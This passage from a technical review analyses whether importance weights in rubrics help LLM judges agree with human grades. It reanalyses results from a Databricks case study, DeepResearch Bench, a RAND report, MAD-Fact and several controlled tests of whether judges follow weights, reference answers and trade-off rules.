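The five judges average 92.3%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points over the baseline, or about 12 answers.

Several of the intervals overlap with the baseline's, but overlap is a poor test here because all the judges graded the same answers. A better one, McNemar's test, uses only the answers on which exactly one of the two judges agreed with the human decision. Xie and colleagues don't report which answers these were, but we can work out the extremes. Even if all of a new judge's errors fell on answers that the baseline got right, the least favorable case, the gains of GPT-4o, Llama 405B and Mixtral would be statistically significant, with p-values below 0.03. In the most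 favorable case, GPT-4o-mini fixed five of the baseline's errors and made no new ones, which gives a p-value of 0.06, so its gain could easily be luck. Whether Llama 70B's gain is significant depends on how many of its errors the baseline also made.

So at least three of the judges really did agree with the human decisions more often than the baseline did.

The paper's own significance tests, an analysis of variance followed by pairwise comparisons, compare the five second-pass judges with each other but leave out the baseline. The tests also seem to use the judges' final scores, although the paper presents them as tests of agreement with people. It reports a p-value of 0.0000 for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B, whose agreement with people differs by only one answer, which is too small a difference to be significant in any sensible test of agreement.

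A judge's final scores show how generous it is, not whether it is right. Xie and colleagues take GPT-4o's high, tightly clustered scores as a sign of good performance, but Mixtral, whose scores they describe as more spread out, agreed with people most often.

### Two changes at once

The baseline and the second-pass judges differ in both model and prompt, so the gain could come from either. The choice of model clearly matters, since the five judges ranged from 88.5% to 95.8% with the same prompt. That 7.3-point spread is larger than the average gain credited to the prompt. Some of the judges might have beaten the baseline without any instruction about importance.

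The closest to a fair comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o. The ordinary version with the new prompt agreed with people on 16 more answers than the customized version without it. But Xie and colleagues say only that the customized model was "trained for our used dataset". That training could have made it better at this task or unusually strict. We also don't know how the first-pass prompt was worded.

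Two more rounds of grading would have separated the explanations, one with the five judges using an ordinary prompt and one with the customized GPT-4o using the new prompt. A later section covers comparisons that avoid this problem by holding the verdicts fixed and changing only the weights.

It is also unclear whether Xie and colleagues tested the prompt on fresh questions. They wrote it by hand to fix a fault they had noticed, and they mention no separate set of questions for developing it. If they adjusted the wording after looking at disagreements among these 192 answers, the gain would probably shrink on new ones.

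### Forgiveness or better judgment?

Even if the gain remained in a new experiment that used the same model throughout, the emphasis on importance might not be the cause. A judge that tolerates omissions accepts more answers, so if the baseline was too strict, almost any instruction to be more lenient would have raised the agreement rate, whether or not it mentioned importance.

The agreement rate can't settle this because it counts both kinds of error together. For example, people might have accepted 170 of the 192 answers as good and rejected 22 as bad. The first row of this table shows one way the baseline's 27 errors could be divided in that case, and the other rows are hypothetical replacements.

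| Judge | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 2 | 85.9% |
| Forgives only harmless omissions | 9 | 2 | 94.3% |
| Forgives too much | 0 | 11 | 94.3% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 22 | 88.5% |

The second and third judges both match GPT-4o's agreement rate, but the third accepts half of the bad answers. The last one matches GPT-4o-mini's rate without reading the answers. Xie and colleagues don't report how many answers people accepted or how each judge's errors divide between accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones, and we need both to tell such judges apart.

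*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, reports its judge's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, which is close to the rates in the case study. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. An instruction to be more forgiving might suit this judge, but it would be a bad idea for a judge with the same agreement rate and the opposite errors.

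Fox and colleagues give a more direct reason for suspicion. They tested whether judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves out something from the consultation, using pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Different prompt wordings changed how readily the judges reported errors but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed notes from clean ones. A prompt about trivial facts could similarly lower the judge's standard for all facts.

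The comparison is imperfect because the judges in the medical study had a transcript of the whole consultation and no reference note. A short reference answer makes omissions easier to find, but finding them may still not be easy. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models saw an original text beside an edited copy and were much worse at spotting deletions than insertions.

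In the medical study, it did help to list the facts from the consultation first and then check whether each one appeared in the note. In a single request, this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the clean ones. Under the case study's prompt, the judge has to give the number of missed facts of each kind but doesn't have to list the facts, and it writes its explanation after the final score. Since a language model writes its output in order, the explanation can't affect the score. A prompt that had the judge first list each fact with its importance might work better, and a person could then check the importance labels.

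### A comparison with the same judges

In a separate evaluation, *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes*, Liu, Zaharia and Datta of Databricks took about 200 questions that employees had asked Databricks Assistant, the company's coding helper. Engineers wrote a short note for each question on what a good answer needs. For a question about deleting all the tables in a database schema, they wrote that the answer should get the table names and then drop each table, or else suggest dropping the entire schema and explain the risks. The same two judges then graded the same answers with and without the notes, a control that the case study lacks.

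People accepted 71.9% of the answers when Llama 3 70B powered the assistant and 79.4% when GPT-4o did. A judge that accepts every answer would therefore agree with people at the same rates.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judge | Answers accepted, without and with notes | Agreement rate, without and with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | 96.9%, 73.1% | 74.7%, 96.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.1%, 65.6% | 76.3%, 91.3% |
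| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 98.1%, 81.3% | 78.8%, 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 91.9%, 68.8% | 77.5%, 84.4% |

Without notes, the judges did little better than if they had accepted every answer, and slightly worse on GPT-4o's answers. With notes, they accepted fewer answers and agreed with people more often. Neither leniency nor a change of model can explain that gain.

The notes pick out a few essentials, which resembles labeling some facts as critical, but unlike weights, they also supply technical knowledge that the judges may have lacked. The gain could come from either the emphasis or the added knowledge. The agreement rates may also be somewhat too high, since some of the engineers who wrote notes also graded answers, and a note might favor one engineer's preferred solution.

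The acceptance rates are somewhat reassuring about the case study. The answers in it also came from Llama 3 70B, although the questions and the retrieval system were different. If people accepted 71.9% of these answers too, 54 of the 192 were bad, and a judge that accepted everything would agree with people only 71.9% of the time. Mixtral made eight errors in total, so it must have rejected at least 46 of the 54 bad answers. On this assumption, the second-pass judges could tell good answers from bad ones quite well. But that wouldn't show that the labels "critical" and "trivial" helped them, because the baseline may just have been a little too strict.

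### Trimming the reference answer

If trivial details in the reference cause the trouble, someone could delete them. Databricks' *Built-in AI judges (MLflow 2)*, the guide to the company's grading tool, recommends listing only the minimal facts that a correct answer must contain. It advises developers who prefer a full reference answer to remove anything that isn't required. The tool's correctness judge also receives the user's question.

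The dataset in the case study uses this tool's column names. Microsoft's documentation for the tool defines a response as correct if it matches the information content of the reference. By that definition, a judge is right to reject an answer for a missing release date, and the mistake is in the reference. We don't know whether the customized GPT-4o used this definition.

For the question about notebooks, an expert would trim the reference once by deleting the sentence about March 2023, and every judge would then work from the same trimmed reference. With the three-tier prompt, a judge has to decide each time which facts are trivial, and two judges may decide differently. Trimming takes more work, because someone has to edit every reference, while the same prompt serves all 192 questions. Trimming also loses any distinction between critical and supporting facts, but the prompt barely makes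 one. Xie and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### Limitations and later work

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the prompt by hand and tested the method on one dataset, and that it may not scale to other material. They suggest generating such prompts automatically.

Every number in the results is measured against human decisions, but the paper doesn't say who made them, how many people graded each answer, or how often those people agreed. This matters more as the agreement rates approach 100%. When Feng and colleagues had two people independently label 400 short factual answers, the two disagreed on 44 (11%). That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the figure is probably high for ordinary ones. But if a single person graded the Databricks answers, a second person might have agreed with the first less often than Mixtral did. Some of the differences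 between the judges would then reflect how well each one happened to match that person's grading habits.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a later test of this prompt with the missing controls. Xie and colleagues posted the paper on February 19, 2025, and have not revised it since. The judges they used are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may need less help, or none, to recognize a trivial detail. A repeat would be inexpensive, because the paper links to the questions and prints the prompt. Five judges grading 192 answers with and without the rule about trivial facts would take 1,920 requests. New human grades, preferably from at least two people per answer, would cost more.

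## Comparisons with human grades in other tasks: reports, expert-marked answers and long factual texts

The Databricks case study changed the judge and the prompt together, so it could not show what the emphasis on importance contributed. A study of AI-written research reports tested the effect of the weights by removing them while keeping the same judge, reports and human grades.

### Research reports

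A deep research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. It grades each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 between the four dimensions, and the benchmark averages the weights from several attempts. In an example about the feasibility of investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15. The judge then writes and weights criteria within each dimension. In another example, about remote work and commercial property, the criterion covering effects on offices, shops and industrial space makes up 0.20 of the comprehensiveness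 mark. If comprehensiveness had a weight of 0.30, this criterion would decide 6% of the total mark.

Next, the judge reads the report beside a reference report by Google's research agent and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The reference is included because judges tended to give uniformly high scores to reports they read alone. A formula combines the weighted scores into one total for the report, T, and one for the reference, R. The final score is T/(T + R), so a report with the same total as the reference gets 0.5, and a report with a total of 6 gets 0.43 if the reference's total is 8.

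This is external weighting, but the judge may see the weights too. Although the scoring prompt itself never mentions weights, it has a slot for the list of criteria, and in a variant with fixed criteria, that list includes the weights.

To check the method, Du and colleagues had three experts per task grade four agents' reports on the 50 Chinese tasks, which took 225 hours in total. The four reports on each task form six pairs, giving 300 pairs on which to compare the judge's preference with the experts'. The last column shows the average rank correlation within a task, excluding 13 tasks on which the experts' ratings were too inconsistent.

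| Grading method | Agreement with experts on pairs | Change from full method (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.33% | – | 0.591 |
| No weights at all | 71.11% | −0.22 | 0.582 |
| No dimension weights | 70.89% | −0.44 | 0.572 |
| No criterion weights | 70.67% | −0.66 | 0.563 |
| Report and reference in swapped positions | 69.56% | −1.77 | 0.555 |
| Same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33% | −3.00 | 0.577 |
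| No reference report | 66.56% | −4.77 | 0.512 |
| One overall score, no criteria or reference | 58.89% | −12.44 | 0.438 |

The weights raised agreement with the experts by 0.22 percentage points, or less than one pair in 300. Dropping one set of weights lowered agreement slightly more than dropping both, which looks like chance. Swapping the positions of the two reports in the prompt had eight times the effect of the weights. The choice of judge also mattered more than the weights. With the full method, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the experts on 68.11% of pairs.

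The correlation formula for weighted sums, given earlier, suggests why the effect was so small. If scores on the four dimensions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a total that uses the weights from the charging-station example has a correlation of 0.99 with an equally weighted total. The two totals put only about 4% of pairs in opposite orders. Even if every reversal were an improvement, agreement would rise by only about four percentage points.

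There was also little room above the judge. The experts agreed with one another on 68.44% of pairs, slightly less often than the judge agreed with them. That comparison may flatter the judge, since the paper defines the human preference by the average of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. (Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 900ths, though, so the researchers may have compared the judge with each expert separately, or run it three times.)

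Mild weights chosen by a language model made almost no difference to the grading of research reports. The experiment provides less evidence about rubrics that put 70% of the weight on one vital criterion, or about weights chosen by experts. It does show that deciding what matters in each task helps, because criteria written for the task beat fixed ones by three points. Leaving a criterion off the list gives it a weight of zero, and choosing what to leave off may be the most important weighting decision in the procedure.

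### Expert-marked answers

For research reports, asking for one overall score was by far the worst method. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The results are compatible, since the prompt that did badly on research reports contained no criteria at all, whereas RAND's gives the judge a full rubric. The RAND team compared five ways to use one:

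- *Single rubric.* One request contains the question, the answer and a description of what each grade means, and the judge returns a grade. This is holistic scoring.
- *Metaprompting.* A language model first rewrites the rubric, adding detailed rules, examples and a persona for the judge.
- *List of items.* The judge checks one required item per request and returns 0 or 1. A program adds up the results, so every item counts the same.
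- *Criteria decomposition.* A language model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimization program looks for the weights that bring the total closest to known grades.
- *Prompt optimization.* A program called DSPy tries out different instructions and examples and keeps the version with the lowest error.

Criteria decomposition and prompt optimization need graded answers to learn from. Expert grades are scarce, so Dev and colleagues created artificial graded answers. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to earn a particular grade, a second model graded them, and the team kept those whose grade matched the intended one. An expert then checked the labels for mistakes.

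The four benchmarks cover quite different tasks. PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by school students, which experts graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, and each grade is how many of three people thought the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has records, graded by biologists from 0 to 6, of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

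Five models acted as judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a share of the grading scale. An error of 13% on the essays is about two thirds of a grade. This table averages the five judges' errors, and a dash means the team did not report that combination.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Prompt optimization |
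|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (essays) | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ (biology) | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA (ordering DNA) | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. On the biology questions, the list of items had a lower average error, mainly because it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had slightly lower errors with the single rubric on these questions. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt.

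In its headline figure, the report credits the single rubric with cutting errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this figure measures the benefit of a better model. It comes from a comparison with two weaker judges that used the same single-rubric prompt: Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano. It therefore doesn't show whether one prompt beats another.

Criteria decomposition was the only method with unequal numerical weights. The judge graded each subcriterion separately, and a formula combined the grades using tuned weights. The single rubric had lower error for all five judges on both benchmarks where the team tried decomposition. The experiment can't show whether the weights caused the difference, because decomposition also replaced the experts' rubric with subcriteria from a language model and had the judge grade them separately. The team didn't test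 the same subcriteria with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of weighting.

The weights were also unlikely to do well because the team tuned them on only 85 artificial examples. By Dawes's rule of thumb, the six subcriteria for the essays required at least 90 examples, and the nine for the harmful requests required at least 135. An essay that GPT-4.1 writes to deserve a 2 also may not have the same faults as a twelve-year-old's essay. The team suspects that the methods tuned on artificial data fitted that data too closely. Cao and colleagues had better results with weights fitted to real comparisons.

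The kind of grade may matter too. Experts graded the essays holistically, so a judge that also grades holistically has an advantage. On HarmBench, a flat refusal should get zero, but a sum of nine subcriteria can easily give it some credit for being relevant or detailed. This is the compensation problem again, and a gate might have fixed it.

None of the five methods put numerical weights in the judge's prompt. The single rubric conveys importance only through its descriptions of the grades, which may, for example, describe a top essay as having an insightful argument and only minor errors. Dev and colleagues recommend this prompt as the default for open-ended tasks, which is sensible for similar tasks given their results. But they did not test whether adding a sentence about how much each quality counts would improve the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem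 before answering and might make better use of such a sentence.

### Facts in long texts

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and the usual measures of factual accuracy count them all equally. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about the largest ethnic minority in China. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. Another names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer gets one of its four claims wrong, so both receive the same score.

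Weighting facts by importance is older than AI judges. In the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 to grade summaries, several people summarize the same text. A fact's weight is the number of their summaries that include it. A few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape. Around the same time, assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government-backed series of contests for search systems, labeled facts "vital" or "okay". Answers lost credit for omitting vital facts but not okay ones, which were much like the trivial facts in the Databricks prompt.

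#### Weights from how often a fact appears

Ning and colleagues replaced the human summarizers with three language models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model writes a reference answer to the question. Another model splits the answers into single claims and merges those with the same meaning. A claim in all three answers has a weight of 4, a claim in two has a weight of 3, and a claim in one has a weight of 2.

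The system then splits the answer under test into claims in the same way. Three AI agents with different roles, such as "critic" and "scientist", search the web, discuss each claim and vote on whether it is true. A formula applies the weights afterwards, and the agents' task does not involve them. The formulas are:

weighted precision = weight of the true claims in the answer / weight of all claims in the answer

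weighted recall = weight of the true claims in the answer / (γ × weight of all reference claims), up to a maximum of 1

Precision falls when an answer contains errors, and recall falls when it leaves things out. γ, which is at most 1, lowers the target for recall because three merged answers contain more than a single good answer needs. With γ at 0.8, an answer can earn full recall with 80% of the total weight. The overall score, F₁, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

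Suppose the question is "Who was Marie Curie?" and the reference answers contain five facts between them.

| Fact | Reference answers that include it | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and her husband discovered radium | 3 | 4 | correct | wrong |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 3 | 4 | correct | missing |
| She was born in Warsaw | 2 | 3 | wrong | missing |
| Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize | 1 | 2 | missing | correct |
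| Her notebooks are still radioactive | 1 | 2 | missing | correct |

Both answers get two facts right and one wrong. If every fact counts the same, each has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/5 and an F₁ of 0.50. The weights tell them apart, here with γ at 1:

| | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Weighted F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8/11 = 0.73 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Answer B | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/15 = 0.27 | 0.35 |

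This calculation gives each wrong claim the weight of the fact it gets wrong. That seems to be the intention, but the paper does not explain how to do it, and looking for the wrong claim itself in the reference answers would not work. If answer B says that Curie discovered uranium, probably no reference answer contains that claim, so it would end up at the bottom of the pyramid with a weight of 1. B's precision would then be 4/5, or 0.80, which is higher than the 0.67 it gets without weights, even though B is wrong about the most important fact.

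To validate the measure, two people with undergraduate degrees rated the models' answers to 50 questions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the weighted F₁ (p = 0.036). Ning and colleagues tested nine models, and a correlation of 0.70 has that p-value with nine data points, so the correlation was apparently calculated from nine average scores, one per model. If so, its standard 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93.

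A more basic problem is that they do not report the correlation for F₁ without weights. It could have been 0.60 or 0.80, so the result shows that the measure as a whole correlates with human ratings, but not that the weights helped. They also do not rank the nine models without weights. They do report that the rankings hardly change when γ goes from 1 to 0.8, but γ is unrelated to the relative importance of facts.

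#### Weights from ratings of relevance and salience

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, take the facts from documents that a search retrieves, such as Wikipedia articles. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, which is how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, which is how central it is to the topic. With equal emphasis on the two ratings, the formulas are

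importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the facts the answer covers / importance of all reference facts

Suppose the judge gives the first two facts about Curie the top rating on both scales. It gives her birthplace 4 for relevance and 3 for salience, her daughter's prize 2 and 2, and the notebooks 2 and 1. The importance scores are then 2, 2, 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 6. Answer A covers 4 of the 6, for a weighted recall of 0.67, while answer B covers 0.75, for a recall of 0.13. This method does not weight precision, so precision is still 2/3 for both answers, and B's error about radium counts no more than A's error about Warsaw.

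When the judge checks whether an answer covers a fact, its prompt contains that fact and the answer's claims, but not the weights. A formula then combines the verdicts. The rating prompt defines salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query among all the sentences provided", which is close to the definition of relevance. Adding the salience and relevance ratings may therefore count the same judgment twice.

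The two methods of setting weights can also fail in different ways. If all three of MAD-Fact's reference models leave out a rare but serious side effect of a drug, the fact is not on the list, and omitting it does not lower a text's score. A search may find the fact, but its weight then depends on how important a single model rates it.

Jafari and colleagues did not compare their measure with human grades. In their main results, for six models on three sets of questions, they count every fact equally, and they report no weighted ranking for comparison. They did measure recall separately on the single most important fact, the top five, and the full set. Models covered the most important facts more reliably than the rest, so weighting should raise recall for most models. If it raises recall by a similar amount for all of them, the ranking will stay the same.

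#### A ranking with and without weights

One benchmark does report both rankings, although its "facts" are the parts of a diagram. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that contain a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In a paper about farming in a Chinese mountain region, for example, an arrow runs from annual precipitation to total grain output. A model reads the text without the diagram and tries to reconstruct the graph. The graphs have 25 factors and 37 arrows on average.

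The judge, DeepSeek v3.2, compares the result with the original. For every factor in the original graph, it first labels the importance as core, intermediate or peripheral and then labels how well the model captured it. It uses similar labels for the arrows. A program turns the labels into numbers and computes

recall = sum of (importance × correctness) / sum of importance

So the judge writes the importance labels, but a formula applies them. Because the judge labels the graph again for each model, the same arrow could count as central for one model and secondary for another. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the model found an arrow when rating the arrow's importance, but it has no such instruction for factors.

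Saklad and colleagues ranked ten models with this method and with a simpler one without weights. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 and a Kendall correlation of 0.778. The Kendall figure means that 5 of the 45 pairs of models switched order. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in both rankings, and the same three models came last in the same order. GPT 5.2 dropped two places and DeepSeek R1 gained two.

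Much of this apparently strong agreement comes from easy comparisons. The ten models range from Llama 3.1 8B, with an F₁ of 0.295, to Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.535, and hardly any scoring method would put those two in the wrong order. All five reversals were among the six models in the middle, which scored between 0.460 and 0.510. These six make 15 pairs, so a third of the close comparisons were reversed.

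The weights may not have caused those reversals. The simpler method also dropped partial credit for approximate matches, and it gave no credit for factors or arrows that the text supports but the original graph lacks. Saklad and colleagues attribute GPT 5.2's fall to the many arrows it proposed, which has little to do with importance. Their judge's scores had correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 with those of other AI judges. They also gave the models the factor names, so that a program could score the arrows without a judge, and got a similar ranking. Neither check involves human grades, so we can't tell which of the two rankings is better.

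## Controlled tests of whether a judge obeys the weights in its prompt

In most of the comparisons with human grades, a formula rather than the judge applied the weights. When the weights are in the prompt, agreement with human grades can't show whether the judge used them or would have applied similar priorities without them.

A controlled test can show whether a judge uses the weights or reaches a sensible verdict without them. The judge compares two answers, each of which meets one criterion that the other fails, with more weight on one of the criteria. It then compares them again with the weights swapped and nothing else changed. The other answer should now win. If the judge picks the same answer both times, it was not using the weights, even if its first verdict looked sensible. The test needs no human graders, because the weights alone determine the correct winner.

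### Two true biographies

*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (Uyar, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind. Uyar built the BioRubric set, which contains pairs of two-sentence biographies, using facts from the public database Wikidata. Both biographies in a pair describe the same person and give the same occupation, but they differ in one further fact, such as an award or a notable work. Both are true, so the judge can't choose by spotting an error. One biography is better only because the rubric gives more weight to the fact it includes.

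Each pair comes with four versions of the rubric: a base version, two paraphrases that keep its meaning, and a version with the weights swapped. Uyar calls this a family. One family concerns Loretta Graziano Breuning. One biography says that she worked in the field of happiness, and the other says management. With invented weights of 3 and 1, the family looks like this:

| Rubric | Weight of "happiness" | Weight of "management" | Correct choice |
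|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | Happiness biography |
| Two paraphrases | 3 | 1 | Happiness biography |
| Swapped | 1 | 3 | Management biography |

The judge Llama-3.1-8B chose the biography with the lower weight under both the base and the swapped rubric. Both verdicts were wrong, but a test that only counted changed verdicts would have passed the judge because its verdict changed with the weights.

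Uyar tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 600 families, and counted how often each judge was right on the base rubric and how often it was right on all four rubrics. Two further measures cover only families in which the judge got the base rubric right. *Sensitivity* is the share of these in which it also got the swapped rubric right, and *invariance* is the share in which it also got both paraphrases right. The table includes a stricter prompt, discussed below, and two imaginary judges for comparison. One always picks the biography it prefers, whatever the rubric, and the other makes a new guess each time.

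| Judge | Base right | All four right | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, stricter prompt | 86.3% | 67.0% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stricter prompt | 57.7% | 13.2% | 39.9% | 67.6% |
| Ignores the weights | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 6% | 50% | 25% |

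Qwen clearly used the weights, but not reliably. With the standard prompt, it got the swapped rubric wrong in about a quarter of the families where it got the base rubric right. Paraphrasing caused fewer errors, even though each family had two paraphrases and only one swap.

Llama's sensitivity was lower than random guessing would produce, which is hard to reconcile with its base score of 72.7%. Swapping two numbers should not make the task harder, but Llama was right on at most 58.5% of the swapped rubrics, even assuming it got the swapped rubric right in every family where it had missed the base one. Something besides the weights therefore probably helped it on the base version. Perhaps the base rubric tends to give more weight to the more impressive fact, or to list the more heavily weighted fact first. In either case, the base score overstates how well Llama followed the weights.

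### The order of the answers

Many judges favor whichever answer they read first, so Uyar showed each pair in both orders and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gave to each biography. Suppose Llama gives the happiness biography a probability of 90% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. Llama picks the first biography both times, but the average favors the happiness biography, because its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 and the management biography's is √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28.

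Llama needed this help because it picked the first biography 92% of the time. On the base rubrics, its two choices conflicted in 94.5% of families, and only one of two conflicting choices can be right. Asking Llama just once, with the biographies in random order, would therefore have given the right answer at most 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

Order explains less of Qwen's failures. In the 184 families where its choice never depended on the order, the share with all four versions right was still 21.7 percentage points below the share with the base right. Uyar also examined 50 of Qwen's failures by hand and attributed 34 to order and 15 to disregard of the rubric. Uyar labeled a failure as order whenever both explanations fit, which tilts the count toward order.

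### A stricter instruction

Telling the judge more firmly to follow the rubric helped Qwen on every measure but made Llama worse. Under the stricter prompt, Llama picked the first biography 99.4% of the time, so the rubric had almost no influence on individual verdicts. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that another approach, giving highly detailed grading instructions, did little to bring judges closer to human ratings.

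The experiment has clear limits. One independent researcher ran it, and both judges are small open models from 2024. The pairs are unusually close by design, so a judge might do better on answers that differ more. Perhaps most importantly, Uyar read each choice from the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B", so the judges could not write out which facts each biography contained and compare their weights. There seems to be no published test that swaps numerical weights on a 2026 model, but several newer studies test related kinds of obedience, and some of them let the judge write out its reasoning.

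### Judges told to follow a reference answer

Uyar's second set, QA-Key, swaps an official answer instead of weights. In one question, the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe is the dobra in the base key and the Eastern Caribbean dollar in the swapped key. The judge sees two answers, one with each currency, and should pick the one that matches the key. Both judges were right on every base question, and they got all four versions right in 98.3% (Qwen) and 97.2% (Llama) of families. Qwen made one of its errors on this currency question, where it chose the dobra with either key. The stricter prompt removed all of Qwen's errors.

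A larger study found much more disobedience. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges that graded one answer at a time, against either the real reference or a false one. The judge's job was to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, true or not. Half the answers matched, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

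| Judge | Accuracy with the real reference | Accuracy with the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The drops were smaller on the other three datasets and for plausible false references. They almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched the judge's knowledge, so the judges could follow the procedure but failed to when the reference conflicted with that knowledge. QA-Key creates the same conflict but produces far fewer errors, possibly because picking the answer that matches a key is easier than calling a false statement "correct".

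Larger models were not consistently better at following the prompt, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. Asking an ordinary model to reason helped less reliably. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning first, the drop on these science questions grew from 48.7 to 66.2 percentage points, though the drop for plausible false references shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop on the science questions to 34.1 points.

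Judges may show less of this resistance to weights, because a weight is a preference and, unlike a reference answer, can't be false. But a judge could resist weights that look perverse, such as 70% for a friendly closing.

### A rule against weighing

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction about trade-offs on more recent models in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Their rule forbids the judge to weigh criteria at all, and explicitly bans inferred weights and majority voting. The judge may name a winner only if one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on some criterion, the judge must return "underdetermined".

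In the simplest version, the judge gets a list of five results instead of the answers themselves. For example, A alone is complete, B alone is concise, and the two are equal on everything else. Six open models, answering without written reasoning, were correct in every case where the results didn't conflict. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, the models picked a winner that the weights ruled out at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

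When Pan and colleagues swapped the labels A and B, the judges picked the same answer again in 577 of these forbidden choices, about a quarter. In all 577, that answer was better on more criteria. So where these judges had a stable preference, they were counting criteria equally, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

Written reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues turned it on in three open models and tested every possible combination of results on five criteria. The models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and they still named a winner whenever the rule required one. However, the longest responses grew from about 17 tokens (word fragments) to between 293 and 1,511.

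The task is harder when the judge has to read the answers and work out the results itself. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B named a forbidden winner in 84 of 400 conflict cases, the larger Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in none. But when Pan and colleagues left the trade-offs unspecified, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state what priority it had used. The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. These results are some of the best evidence that a strong judge will follow a stated rule about trade-offs, and that it will apply priorities it doesn't state when no rule is given.

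A judge that followed its rule perfectly still disagreed with people. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers on which four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. In all 16, its own verdicts on the criteria showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly. Better weights would not have fixed the disagreement, because it came from verdicts that differed from the raters'.

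### Priorities in words

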